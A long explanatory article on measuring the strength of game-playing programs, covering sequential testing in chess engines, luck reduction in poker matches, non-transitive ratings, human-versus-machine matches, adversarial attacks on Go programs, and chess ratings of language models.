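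The sequential probability ratio test lets the tester check the results after every game without this problem. The tester chooses two hypotheses in advance, such as "the new version is equal" and "the new version is 100 points stronger". The new version would win 50% of games under the first and 64% under the second. Each win adds ln(0.64/0.50), or about 0.25, to a running total, and each loss subtracts ln(0.50/0.36), or about 0.33. The total is the logarithm of how many times more likely the results are under the second hypothesis than under the first. The tester accepts the second hypothesis if the total reaches an upper limit and rejects it if the total reaches a lower one.

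The limits depend on the error rates the tester will tolerate. Stockfish's developers allow a 5% error rate in each direction, and the forum thread *SPRT questions* gives the resulting limits as ±2.94, which is ln(0.95/0.05). In the example, 12 straight wins or 9 straight losses would end the test. If either hypothesis is true, the test takes about 65 games on average, roughly half as many as a fixed-length match with the same error rates.

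Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes two stages of testing for an ordinary change. The new version first plays the old one in short games, with 10 seconds per side plus a tenth of a second per move. If it passes, it plays games six times as long. The short test compares a gain of 0 Elo points with a gain of 2, and the long test compares 0.5 with 2.5. According to Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, these are "normalized" Elo points, which adjust for how much results vary, so that the expected length of a test doesn't depend on the draw rate. In recent tests, one normalized point has been equal to about half an ordinary Elo point.

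Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records a change that gained about 1.5 ordinary Elo points. It passed the short test after 89,472 games, with only 396 more wins than losses, and the long test after 95,880 games. A larger improvement, recorded in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251228-1359* (2025), passed its first test after 14,992 games.

Developers who remove code use a more lenient comparison, −1.75 against 0.25, because they only need to show that the simpler version isn't noticeably worse. One simplification in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260208-1422* (2026) passed after 517,472 short games, with 304 more losses than wins. The test took so many games because the result was close to the midpoint between the two hypotheses, where each new game adds little to the total on average.

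A change that has no effect in either short or long games passes the short test about 5% of the time and both tests less than once in 400 attempts. Volunteers try so many ideas that some useless changes must still get in. But most of the accepted gains seem to be real, since Stockfish's developers measured version 18 as up to 46 points stronger than version 17.

Sequential tests still have to use playing conditions that match the claim. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251122-0656* (2025) describes a set of adjustments that failed a test of 108,320 short games but passed one of 43,272 long games. The developer attributed this to the benefit growing with thinking time, so testing only short games would have led to the wrong conclusion about serious play.

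Testers should also choose hypotheses that suit the size of the difference they expect. Testers of another engine, Komodo, used Stockfish's settings of the time to compare two versions, one of which searched a move deeper for one side. The test didn't stop until the score reached 149 wins, 30 losses and 94 draws, long after the winner was obvious. In *sprt and margin of error*, Linscott replied that those settings were tuned for small improvements and that a tester expecting a difference of 60 or 70 points would choose different ones.

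### Duplicate deals and the Claudico match

More games reduce the effect of luck, but a tester can also remove some of it. In chess, White has an advantage, which *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* estimates at about 35 Elo points. Stockfish's testers have the two versions play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game, and they analyse the results in pairs.

Poker players do something similar with duplicate deals. In 2015 Claudico, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, played 20,000 hands against each of four leading professionals. The game was two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, in which players may bet up to all of their chips. Ganzfried (2015) explains in *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* that the organisers paired the professionals and put the members of each pair in separate rooms. Both members played the same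 deals with the hands swapped, so one held the cards that Claudico held against the other.

In an example from Ganzfried, who helped create Claudico, one human has a pair of aces against the program's pair of kings and wins $5,000, which looks like a success for the human. The human's partner then has the kings against the program's aces and loses $10,000, so the program has played better over the two hands.

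After 80,000 hands, the humans were 732,713 chips ahead. Poker players measure such a lead in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. The big blind was 100 chips, so the humans had won 9.16 big blinds per 100 hands. That is a large margin, since strong professionals usually win about 5, according to *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026).

The university nevertheless announced a "statistical tie". Its press release, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), quoted the project's leader, Tuomas Sandholm, who called the tie "a tremendous achievement". Card Player's headline was *Poker Pros Win Contest Against World's Top Bot*. Ganzfried also considered the result a fairly decisive win for the humans, and noted that it was statistically significant at the 90% level but not at 95%.

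If Ganzfried used the usual two-sided test, equal players would produce a lead this large, for one side or the other, between 5% and 10% of the time. The 95% range for the humans' true advantage would run from about zero, or slightly below it, to nearly 20 big blinds per 100 hands. "Tie" is a poor description of this result, because showing that two players are about equal requires a narrow range around zero, and this range was wide, with zero near one end. The humans were probably better, though the evidence fell just short of the usual standard of proof.

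Crowe (2015), in *Human Pros Dominating Poker AI*, reported that the humans led by 626,892 chips after 42,100 of the 80,000 hands, about halfway through the match. In the comments on Slashdot's *Poker Pros Win Against AI, But Experts Peg Match As Statistical Draw*, a reader quoted a statement that a lead of about 600,000 chips was significant, and wondered how a larger final lead could be a tie. Both can be true if that threshold applied at halfway. The typical swing from luck grows with the square root of the number of hands, so a threshold of 600,000 chips after 42,100 hands becomes about 830,000 after 80,000. The humans added only 105,821 chips in the second half and finished 732,713 ahead, below that threshold. If the organisers had stopped at halfway because the lead looked convincing, they would have made the same mistake as the chess tester who keeps checking the score.

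### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

Duplicate deals still leave a lot of luck in the results. The two members of a pair may bet differently and reach different situations, and a good player also bluffs at random, sometimes at a bad moment. AIVAT, a method from Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2018), removes much more of the luck.

The tester first needs a value function, a rule that estimates how many chips a player can expect to win from any situation. AIVAT then uses these estimates to correct the result of each hand for the luck of the cards. Suppose that one card in four would raise the program's expected winnings to 400 chips, and the other three would lower them to 0. The average before the card is dealt is 100. If the good card comes, AIVAT subtracts 300 chips from the program's result. If another card comes, it adds 100. One subtraction of 300 and three additions of 100 cancel out, so over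 many hands the correction doesn't change the average result.

The correction still averages zero even if the value function is wrong. If the function values the good card at 1,000 chips instead of 400, the average is 250, and the correction is −750 a quarter of the time and +250 otherwise. A poor value function removes less luck, and may even add noise, but it doesn't favour either player.

AIVAT also applies the same correction to the program's own random choices. If the program bluffs with a certain hand 30% of the time, the tester knows that probability and can compare the value of bluffing with the average value of all its options. AIVAT does not need to correct for the opponent's choices, so it can evaluate a match against a human whose strategy nobody knows.

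Finally, AIVAT also uses the other hands the program might have held. The opponent couldn't see the program's cards, so would have acted the same way whatever they were. The tester can therefore calculate what the program would have won with each possible hand after the same betting, and average these results, weighting each by how likely the program was to bet that way with that hand. This average replaces the single observed result, and the corrections use the same kind of average.

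In tests between poker programs, AIVAT cut the standard deviation of the results by about 68%, to just under a third. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of hands, about a tenth of the hands are then enough for the same precision. Burch and colleagues got a larger reduction with DeepStack, a program that played 33 professionals in late 2016. With DeepStack's more accurate value estimates, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 85%, which reduced the number of hands needed by a factor of 44.

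DeepStack won about 49 big blinds per 100 hands over the whole match, ±22 before the correction and ±4 after it. The correction was most useful for individual opponents. Before it, DeepStack had lost to Dmitry Lesnoy by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands, ±75, which was almost no evidence of who was better. After it, DeepStack was ahead by 41, ±14. In a separate series of 28 short tournaments, DeepStack won 14 and lost 14. The AIVAT estimate of its chance of winning a tournament was 59%, give or take about 2 percentage points.

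AIVAT can also mislead if the tester chooses the value function after seeing the results. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, demonstrated this with 10,000 hands played by another program, Pluribus, and human professionals. When they tuned the value function to minimize variance, they got the absurd result that every player at the table was winning by a huge margin. When they tuned it for statistical significance instead, they could "prove" that any given player was winning, or that the same player was losing. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased requires a value function that doesn't depend on the hands being evaluated, so Kim and Sandholm advise testers to settle on it beforehand.

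Provost and colleagues now use AIVAT to rate language models over 5,000 hands each. Tournaments without such a correction can leave much of a ranking undecided. In *Poker Arena* (2026), four of the seven models were still too close to rank after 50 tournaments.

### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

All these methods reduce the error in a score against particular opponents. A rating predicts results even between players who have never met. This assumes that strength is transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The moves in rock-paper-scissors can't be ranked this way, because each one beats one of the others and loses to the other.

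Suppose program A beats program B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. In a tournament where each plays the others equally often, all three score 50% and get the same rating. The Elo formula then wrongly predicts an even match for every pair. More games would make the ratings more precise without improving the predictions.

The ratings also depend on which other programs enter, so anyone who chooses the entrants can change the ranking without changing any of the programs. If nine copies of B join the tournament, A scores 83% because it mostly plays opponents it beats, while C scores 17%. The best-fitting Elo ratings then place A about 515 points above C and predict that A will beat C in 95% of their games, but A wins only 10%.

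Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a remedy called multidimensional Elo in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018). Each player has an ordinary rating plus extra numbers that describe its style. The simplest version uses two, x and y. To predict a game between A and B, the formula adds x_A·y_B − y_A·x_B to the rating gap (in suitable units) before converting the total into A's chance of winning. This term changes sign when the players swap places, so it lowers B's predicted chance by as much as it raises A's.

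The three programs have equal ordinary ratings, and their points A, B and C are equally spaced around a circle. The extra term then raises A's chance of beating B, B's of beating C and C's of beating A by the same amount, to 90% if the circle is the right size. More complicated cycles need more pairs of numbers, and the tester needs enough games between the different pairs of players to estimate them.

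Real games usually mix both patterns. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) mentions cycles in the video games StarCraft II, Age of Empires II and Dota 2, but argues that results between many players are still transitive. It mainly criticises Elo for assuming that rating gaps add up. If A scores 64% against B and B scores 64% against C, Elo predicts that A will score 76% against C. A might well be the favourite but score 70% or 85%. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found cycles in human chess, after grouping players by rating.

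A single rating is thus a reasonable summary for chess, as long as the tester checks it against the results of individual pairings. If a program keeps losing to an opponent rated 200 points below it, over enough games to rule out luck, the program has a weakness against that opponent that its rating doesn't show.

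## Matches against human champions and against opponents built to find weaknesses

Journalists and developers often call a program "superhuman" after it beats a champion. The word can mean that the program beats almost all players, that it beats the best human players, or that nobody can find a reliable way to beat it. These claims need different evidence. Public games against thousands of ordinary players test average strength, and a champion match tests the program against a few of the best. To learn whether a reliable way to beat the program exists, testers have to search for one.

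### Deep Blue and AlphaGo

IBM built Deep Blue to beat the world chess champion under tournament conditions. Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, beat it 4–2 in 1996, and IBM upgraded the machine for a rematch in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game, lost the second, drew the next three and lost the last in 19 moves, so Deep Blue won the match 3½–2½.

IBM's team knew far more about Kasparov's play than he knew about the machine's. The team, which included grandmasters, could study his whole career, but IBM refused to give him records of the new machine's practice games. The rules also let the team adjust the program between games, so a weakness that Kasparov noticed in one game might be gone by the next. He tried to avoid positions the team had prepared the machine for, and in the last game he chose a defence he rarely played.

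In the second game, Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and made a quiet move that Kasparov thought no machine would find. He hinted that a person had intervened and asked for the logs, the machine's record of its calculations. IBM declined during the match but published them later. Nobody has produced evidence of human help, but the moves alone couldn't show whether a person had helped, as was also true of the Mechanical Turk. Afterwards, IBM retired Deep Blue and turned down a rematch, which would have been the simplest check.

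The close score therefore shows only that Deep Blue was near the level of a champion who had been unable to prepare for it. Preparation was less of an issue in 2006, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to the commercial program Deep Fritz. He had received a copy of the program weeks in advance, and the rules restricted changes to it during the match.

In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players of the previous decade, in Seoul. Lee could study only five published games, which an earlier and weaker version had played against the European champion five months before. He lost the first three games and won the fourth with a surprising move in the centre, move 78. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, reported that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was still about 70% on move 79 and fell sharply only on move 87. Lee had found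 a position that the program badly misjudged, but he had only one game left in which to find another, and he lost that game.

AlphaGo's later results left little doubt that it could beat the best humans in ordinary play. After the 60 straight online wins, it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017. Ke lost one game by only half a point, but that margin is a poor measure of the gap between them because AlphaGo chose moves to maximise its chance of winning rather than its lead. DeepMind then retired the program from competition. It never released AlphaGo for others to play, so nobody could find out whether Lee's win was luck or came from a method that could be repeated.

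### Libratus and Pluribus

After professionals beat the poker program Claudico in 2015, its developers at Carnegie Mellon University built a new program, Libratus, from scratch. In January 2017, Libratus played two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four leading specialists. Two of them had also played Claudico, according to Communications of the ACM. The match lasted 20 days and 120,000 hands, with a prize pool of $200,000.

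Libratus finished 1,766,250 chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*. That is 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands, about three times what a strong professional usually wins. Libratus beat each of its four opponents individually, and its developers reported a statistical significance of 99.98%. These figures imply a 95% range of very roughly 7 to 23 big blinds per 100 hands.

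The length of the match also gave the humans time to study the program and compare notes between sessions. One promising target was how poker programs simplify the game. Poker has too many possible bets to consider separately, so a program may treat a bet of $101 as a bet of $100, and an opponent can look for odd amounts that it handles badly. Brown and Sandholm (2017) explain that when an opponent made a bet outside Libratus's simplified game, Libratus worked out a new strategy for the rest of the hand with that exact bet included. It also used its opponents' bets to decide which missing parts of its overall strategy to fill in. The result might have been closer against a fixed version, because Libratus kept repairing the weaknesses the humans found.

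Pluribus followed in 2019 and played six-player poker. In the main experiment, it played 10,000 hands against 13 professionals, five at a time. The organisers paid the players according to their results and gave each one a fixed alias so that everyone could track the others' habits. Pluribus did not adapt to its opponents, so anything they learned about how it played stayed true. Carnegie Mellon University announced that all 13 professionals had won more than $1 million at poker, and that Pluribus also beat Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, who each played 5,000 hands against five copies of it.

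After the AIVAT correction for luck, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands against the 13 professionals, with a standard error of 2.5 and a 95% range from about zero to 9.7. Statistically, this is about as strong as the evidence that the humans were better than Claudico in the match Carnegie Mellon had called a tie. But in Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Noam Brown, who developed Pluribus with Sandholm, said of Pluribus's result that he would "certainly characterize that as a superhuman performance". Pluribus was probably better than its opponents, and the games against Elias and Ferguson support this, but the evidence that Libratus was better than its opponents is much stronger.

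"Unbeatable" is also hard to define in a six-player game. In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, there is always an equilibrium strategy that cannot lose on average to any opponent, as long as the players take turns in each seat. With more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees this. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm illustrate the problem with a game in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be far from all the others. Any evenly spaced arrangement is an equilibrium, but if each player picks a point from a different one, their points will probably not be evenly spaced. Brown and Sandholm therefore chose the practical goal of consistently beating strong humans.

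### AlphaStar's speed and view of the map

StarCraft II is a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that its program AlphaStar had won five games against each of two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. All ten games used the same map, and both sides always played the same one of the game's three factions, which was not the one Wünsch normally played. DeepMind also used several versions of AlphaStar, which made it harder for the players to apply what they learned in one game to the next.

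Most of the dispute was about speed. Professionals typically perform 250 to 350 actions per minute, and DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280. But a human's total includes many redundant clicks, and AlphaStar's actions were precise. The average over a whole game also doesn't show AlphaStar's bursts of more than 1,000 actions per minute in important battles, when it controlled many separate units better than any person could.

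AlphaStar could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a human has to move a camera around. In a live game that month, DeepMind used a newer version that had to move the camera too, and Komincz won. He repeatedly threatened AlphaStar's base with a small force carried by air, and AlphaStar kept turning its main army back to respond. The game shows that an able human could find a flaw while playing, but it was only one game against a version with less training, so it doesn't show how much the camera mattered.

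Fast reactions can make a program look better at strategy than it is. Brown told VentureBeat that programs have long beaten people at the shooting game Counter-Strike, which involves teamwork and planning, because quick reflexes and accurate aim are enough to do well. Anyone claiming that a program is a better strategist has to limit its speed to a human level, or at least measure how much of its success depends on speed.

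DeepMind's next test addressed many of these complaints. In the summer of 2019, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's European ranking ladder against people who had agreed they might face it. It used a camera view, played all three factions and could make at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds (264 per minute). It reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each faction and ranked above 99.8% of active players. This is good evidence that AlphaStar was strong on average under fairly equal conditions, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against the very best players. Because it played anonymously, opponents could not study it, so the test did not show whether it had an exploitable habit like the one Komincz found.

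### OpenAI Five and the public

OpenAI tested OpenAI Five, its program for playing the video game Dota 2, against both champions and the public. In Dota 2, two teams of five each try to destroy the other's base. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI Five beat Team OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The score alone is modest evidence that OpenAI Five was the stronger team, because a team with a 22% chance of winning each game would still win both about 5% of the time.

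*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the conditions of OpenAI Five's matches. Players normally choose from 117 characters, called heroes, but these games allowed only 17. The rules also excluded several items that let a player control more than one unit. Hand-written code, not the trained network, decided which items to buy. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, compared with about 250 for a typical human. It also received all the available information at every step, while a human has to click around the screen to find it. Berner and colleagues did not think this gave the program a significant advantage, but they report no experiment that measured it.

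OG's players knew thousands of combinations of heroes and items that the restricted rules made useless. The match therefore showed that OpenAI Five could beat champions at a reduced version of Dota 2. OpenAI ended the project without testing whether the system could learn the full game.

Berner and colleagues recognised that a single match couldn't show whether creative opponents would find a weakness, so OpenAI let anyone play against OpenAI Five from 18 to 21 April. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. People often quit when they were losing, or even right after choosing heroes, and OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins. Without those, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117 games, or 99.0%.

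Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. VentureBeat reports that within days, players who were not champions found strategies that reliably beat the program. The totals are consistent with this, but each of the 29 teams won at least once, which leaves only 13 more wins, so very few teams can have won repeatedly. The public games showed that the program's average result was a poor guide to what the most inventive opponents could do. Four days was too short to find out whether those few teams could teach their method to everyone else, which a company planning to release such a system would want to know.

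After the match with OG, OpenAI trained a much more effective opponent, Rerun, from scratch with the final version of its training software. Rerun took about a fifth of the computing power used to train OpenAI Five and beat it in more than 98% of games. Berner and colleagues present this as a test of their training methods, but it also shows that a program that beats world champions can still lose almost every game to another program.

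### Exploitability

Rerun simply played better. A program can also have a specific weakness that lets an opponent that is much weaker overall beat it. Exploitability measures the worst such weakness as the average amount a player loses to the opponent best suited to beat it, compared with what perfect play would lose.

For example, suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Against opponents who choose all three equally often, this player breaks even, so the weakness would not show in a tournament against them. But an opponent who always chooses paper wins half the rounds, loses a quarter and draws the rest. If a win is worth one point and a loss is worth minus one, the player loses an average of a quarter of a point per round, which is the player's exploitability. A player who chooses all three equally often has an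 exploitability of zero.

In small games, researchers can calculate exploitability exactly. In 2015, the program Cepheus came so close to perfect play in two-player limit hold'em, where the rules fix the size of each bet, that even its ideal opponent would win less than a thousandth of a big blind per hand. The calculation covers every possible opponent, so researchers don't need test matches to know that Cepheus is hard to beat. No-limit hold'em has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points, too many for such a calculation. For games of that size, a tester can build one opponent that tries to exploit the program and measure how much that opponent wins. The ideal opponent would win at least as much, so the result is a lower limit on exploitability.

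Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested poker programs for weaknesses with a method called local best response. The method needs access to the program's strategy so that, at any point in a hand, the tester can look up how likely the program would be to fold, call or bet with each of the 1,326 possible pairs of private cards. After every action the program takes, the method uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the program holds each pair. For example, if the program would always make a certain bet with two aces but only a tenth of the time with two particular weak cards, seeing that bet makes the aces ten times more likely relative to the weak cards than before.

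The method then estimates the value of each action, assuming that nobody bets again. Suppose the pot holds 10 big blinds and the tester's hand would win 60% of the time. Checking, which means continuing without a bet, is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. Now suppose a bet of 10 would make the program fold 60% of the time, and the tester's hand would beat the hands that call 40% of the time. If the program calls, the tester either gains 20 or loses 10, for an average of 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2. The bet is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8, so the method bets instead of checking.

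Lisý and Bowling tested four programs that had entered the Annual Computer Poker Competition, including the second- and third-placed programs from 2016. In matches among that year's top three, the margins were less than 0.024 big blinds per hand. Against local best response, an opponent built to find weaknesses, all four programs lost more than 3 big blinds per hand, over four times the 0.75 they would have lost by immediately folding every hand. Most of the losses came from the programs treating similar cards as identical.

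The programs' ranking also changed. Slumbot had finished ahead of Act1 in the competition and had beaten it head to head, but Act1 lost less to local best response. Matches and exploitability tests can rank two programs differently because match results depend on who entered, while exploitability results depend on the most damaging opponent the tester could build.

Local best response can also miss a weakness when its bet sizes are restricted. Lisý and Bowling tried it on a fifth program, which treated every combination of cards separately but allowed for only a few bet sizes. When they limited local best response to those same bets, it lost 0.536 big blinds per hand, although an exact calculation showed that the ideal opponent would win 0.09. With 56 options, local best response won 2.4 big blinds per hand.

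Lisý and Bowling's tests came before Libratus's match, so they don't show how exploitable Libratus was. Brown and Sandholm proved a limit on the risk from reworking its strategy during a hand. If Libratus's estimates of what the opponent could win are off by at most x, the new strategy is at most 2x more exploitable than the best one available for that part of the game. The theorem doesn't cover the rest of the strategy, so the claim that Libratus was hard for anyone to beat rests on four experts failing to beat it in 20 days.

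### Beating KataGo without playing good Go

Opponents seldom have access to a poker program's full strategy. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did not need that much access to attack KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They could show its network any position and see its preferred moves, but could not see its internal numbers.

Researchers trained an attacking program, or adversary, by having it play against fixed copies of KataGo. Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves, and their search treats the opponent as a copy of themselves. The adversary instead used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from its own moves because the aim was to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

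The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo with search turned off. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Those rules count stones that human players would agree to remove as dead, so the adversary arguably exploited the rules rather than outplaying KataGo. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version.

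The researchers repeated the training against the protected version, and the new adversary found a real weakness in KataGo's play. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually rates its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the ordinary version of KataGo, set to search deeply enough to be much stronger than any human. When KataGo examined about 10 million positions per move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly 58% to 84%.

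This adversary plays Go poorly, and human amateurs beat it easily, but it beats KataGo with one trick. KataGo beats the amateurs, so no single rating scale can describe all three results.

One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would be almost certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the method against several other leading Go programs. KataGo now resembles the machine that Burden imagined, which can beat a champion but lose to an amateur who knows what to do.

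KataGo remains far stronger than people who play ordinary Go, but these results show that it wasn't hard to beat. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo heavily since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. Years of public use can therefore fail to reveal a weakness that a deliberate search finds. The search took substantial computing power, with training the adversary using about 14% as much as training KataGo, but the person who copied the method needed only the game records.

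Wang and colleagues caution that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Still, other developers' programs had the same weakness, and all of those with public designs learned similarly, by playing against themselves. AlphaGo also learned largely this way, so it may have had the weakness too. A match against Lee or Ke would have been very unlikely to reveal it, because a champion has no reason to try a strategy that loses to amateurs.

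### Attempts to repair KataGo

Developers who learn of a weakness can train the program to avoid it, but this may defeat only the attack they have seen. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs by training new adversaries against each one.

KataGo's developers had already tried the simplest defence. From December 2022, they started a small share of its practice games from positions with the ring attack under way. The resulting versions learned to beat the original adversary, but adversaries given more training could beat them again with a somewhat different ring. Another adversary used an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones and then cannot take one back because of a rule against repeating positions.

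Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest adversary and trained the adversary against the new KataGo. The final KataGo reliably beat the adversaries from all earlier rounds. It was still vulnerable to the adversary from the last round, and to a new one trained separately with less than 5% of KataGo's computing power.

The researchers also tested whether the weakness came from the type of neural network most Go programs use. That type combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might miss a large ring. They trained a new program with a different type, a vision transformer, and estimated that it reached the level of top human players. An adversary using the ring attack beat it too.

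| Defence | New adversary's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 version | 91% | 512 |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of training, separately trained adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of training, last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

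The defences helped. Before them, adversaries beat KataGo almost every time, even when it searched deeply. The separately trained adversary's win rate against the nine-round version fell from 81% to 4% when that version examined 4,096 positions per move instead of 512. But none of the defended programs learned to avoid every variant of the ring attack, which a human player who knows about it can easily do. These figures apply to versions up to May 2024, and later versions might do better or worse.

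If Tseng and colleagues had tested the defended programs only against the original adversary, they would have concluded that the defences worked. Anyone who claims that a program is hard to beat should therefore describe the search that failed to beat it, including the access the attackers had, the computing power they used, and whether they could adapt to the latest version. In a game as large as Go, where nobody can calculate exploitability exactly, a failed search of a stated size is the best evidence available, and it gives later testers a specific level of effort to exceed.

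## Language models in chess, poker and social games

Deep Blue, AlphaGo and Libratus were each built to play one type of game, but a language model can attempt any game that can be described in words. Testers can therefore use games to compare language models on planning, handling uncertainty and dealing with other players, though the scores depend heavily on how testers present the game and which opponents the models face.

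### Turning a game into text

Language models play chess in Game Arena, a set of contests that Google runs on its data-science site, Kaggle. Before each move, the software running the game sends the model the position in a standard one-line notation, the moves so far and the colour it is playing. The prompt asks the model to reason step by step and to play its strongest legal move. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues explain in *Game Arena* (2026) that a model not told to play its strongest move might reasonably try to play a friendly or entertaining game. They include the list of moves because some earlier models had trouble reading the one-line notation.

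The harness doesn't list the legal moves. If the model gives an illegal one, the harness reports only that the move was illegal, and the model tries again. After four failed attempts, it loses the game. The strongest model needed fewer than one retry per five games, while DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 needed more than five per game and often more than ten. Most errors came late in the game, and a common one was leaving the king in check.

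Models that reason at length are slow and expensive to test. In a benchmark from the poker training company GTO Wizard, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 took 636 hours and cost $1,915 to play 5,000 hands, or nearly eight minutes and about 38 cents per hand. A volunteer-run chess leaderboard pays about $4 per game for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at its high reasoning setting. Measuring a rating to within ±10 points takes about 4,600 games between equally strong players, which would cost around $18,000 at that price. Many published chess ratings for language models are therefore based on a few dozen games or fewer.

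### Chess in Game Arena

Google opened Game Arena in August 2025 with a three-day chess knockout between eight models. All four quarter-finals ended 4–0 (Pinhata, 2025, *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1*), and OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final (Chess.com, *OpenAI's o3 Crushes Grok 4 In Final*). The Spectator's chess column called the quality of play "woeful", but noted that most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

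A knockout gives each model only a few games, so Game Arena bases its rankings on the all-play-all matches. Google had promised more than a hundred of these games per pair. The organisers told Chessdom that the first ranking used at least 40. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues also used 40, half with each colour.

Their standings, published in September 2026, cover 11 models that were available in February. Gemini 3 Pro leads with a rating of 1325 (95% range 1217 to 1428), just ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 1297, and o3 is third at 1009. These ratings can't be compared with human ratings because the scale sets the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, to zero, so only the gaps between models are meaningful. For example, o3 is 236 points ahead of Grok 4, which corresponds to an expected score of about 80% for o3 when the two play, in line with the result of the exhibition final.

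Almost every game began with the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, so a high rating might have reflected one well-memorised line. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues checked this by starting games from 20 popular openings instead, and the models' ranking barely changed. Using Stockfish to judge the positions, they found that the models were about equal in the opening and that the gaps between them widened in the middle of the game.

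Google DeepMind helped build this test, and Google's own models lead it. However, the harness and game records are public, so anyone can check the results, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro did badly in Game Arena's poker.

### A model rated both 2178 and 1149

The volunteer-run leaderboard, in a copy of 15 November 2026, rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2178 with high reasoning. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary of another leaderboard written by Anthropic's Claude, gives the same model 1149 and describes that as novice strength. The tests differ in several ways:

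| Test | What sets the scale | After an illegal move | Error bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game Arena | Weakest model fixed at 0 | Three retries, then a loss | About ±100 |
| Volunteer-run leaderboard | Engines and a random mover with fixed ratings, matched to the chess site Lichess | One retry, then a loss | ±205 for Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) |
| *ChessBench* | Not stated | Loss | Not stated |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had played only 18 games at the high reasoning setting, but luck can't explain the disagreement. Its 95% range is 1973 to 2384 at that setting and 1923 to 2152 at medium reasoning, where it had played 60 games.

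A difference in rating scale explains only part of the gap. Lichess ratings run higher than those of the international chess federation, FIDE, but even after converting 2178 to about 2040 on the FIDE scale, as the volunteer-run leaderboard estimates, a gap of roughly 900 points remains. A different zero point would also shift every model's rating by the same amount, yet GPT-5.5 is only 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on ChessBench and more than 1,600 points behind it on the volunteer-run leaderboard. GPT-5.5 would be expected to score 46% against Gemini with the ChessBench ratings and almost nothing with the leaderboard's.

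Illegal moves could matter more. ChessBench multiplies the share of moves that are legal by the share of games without an illegal move, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 0.81, so at most 19% of its games can have ended in a forfeit. Against equal opponents, forfeiting 19% of games would lower its score from 50% to 40.5% and its rating by about 67 points. The drop would be larger against weak opponents. Even if Gemini won all its remaining games, its score would be 81%, and the Elo formula would place it only about 250 points above them. Forfeits could therefore explain much of the gap only if ChessBench mostly paired Gemini with weak players.

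The amount of reasoning can have a larger effect than any of these. On the volunteer-run leaderboard, the older Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at high reasoning (51 games) and 623 at medium (34 games). The ChessBench summary doesn't give each model's reasoning setting.

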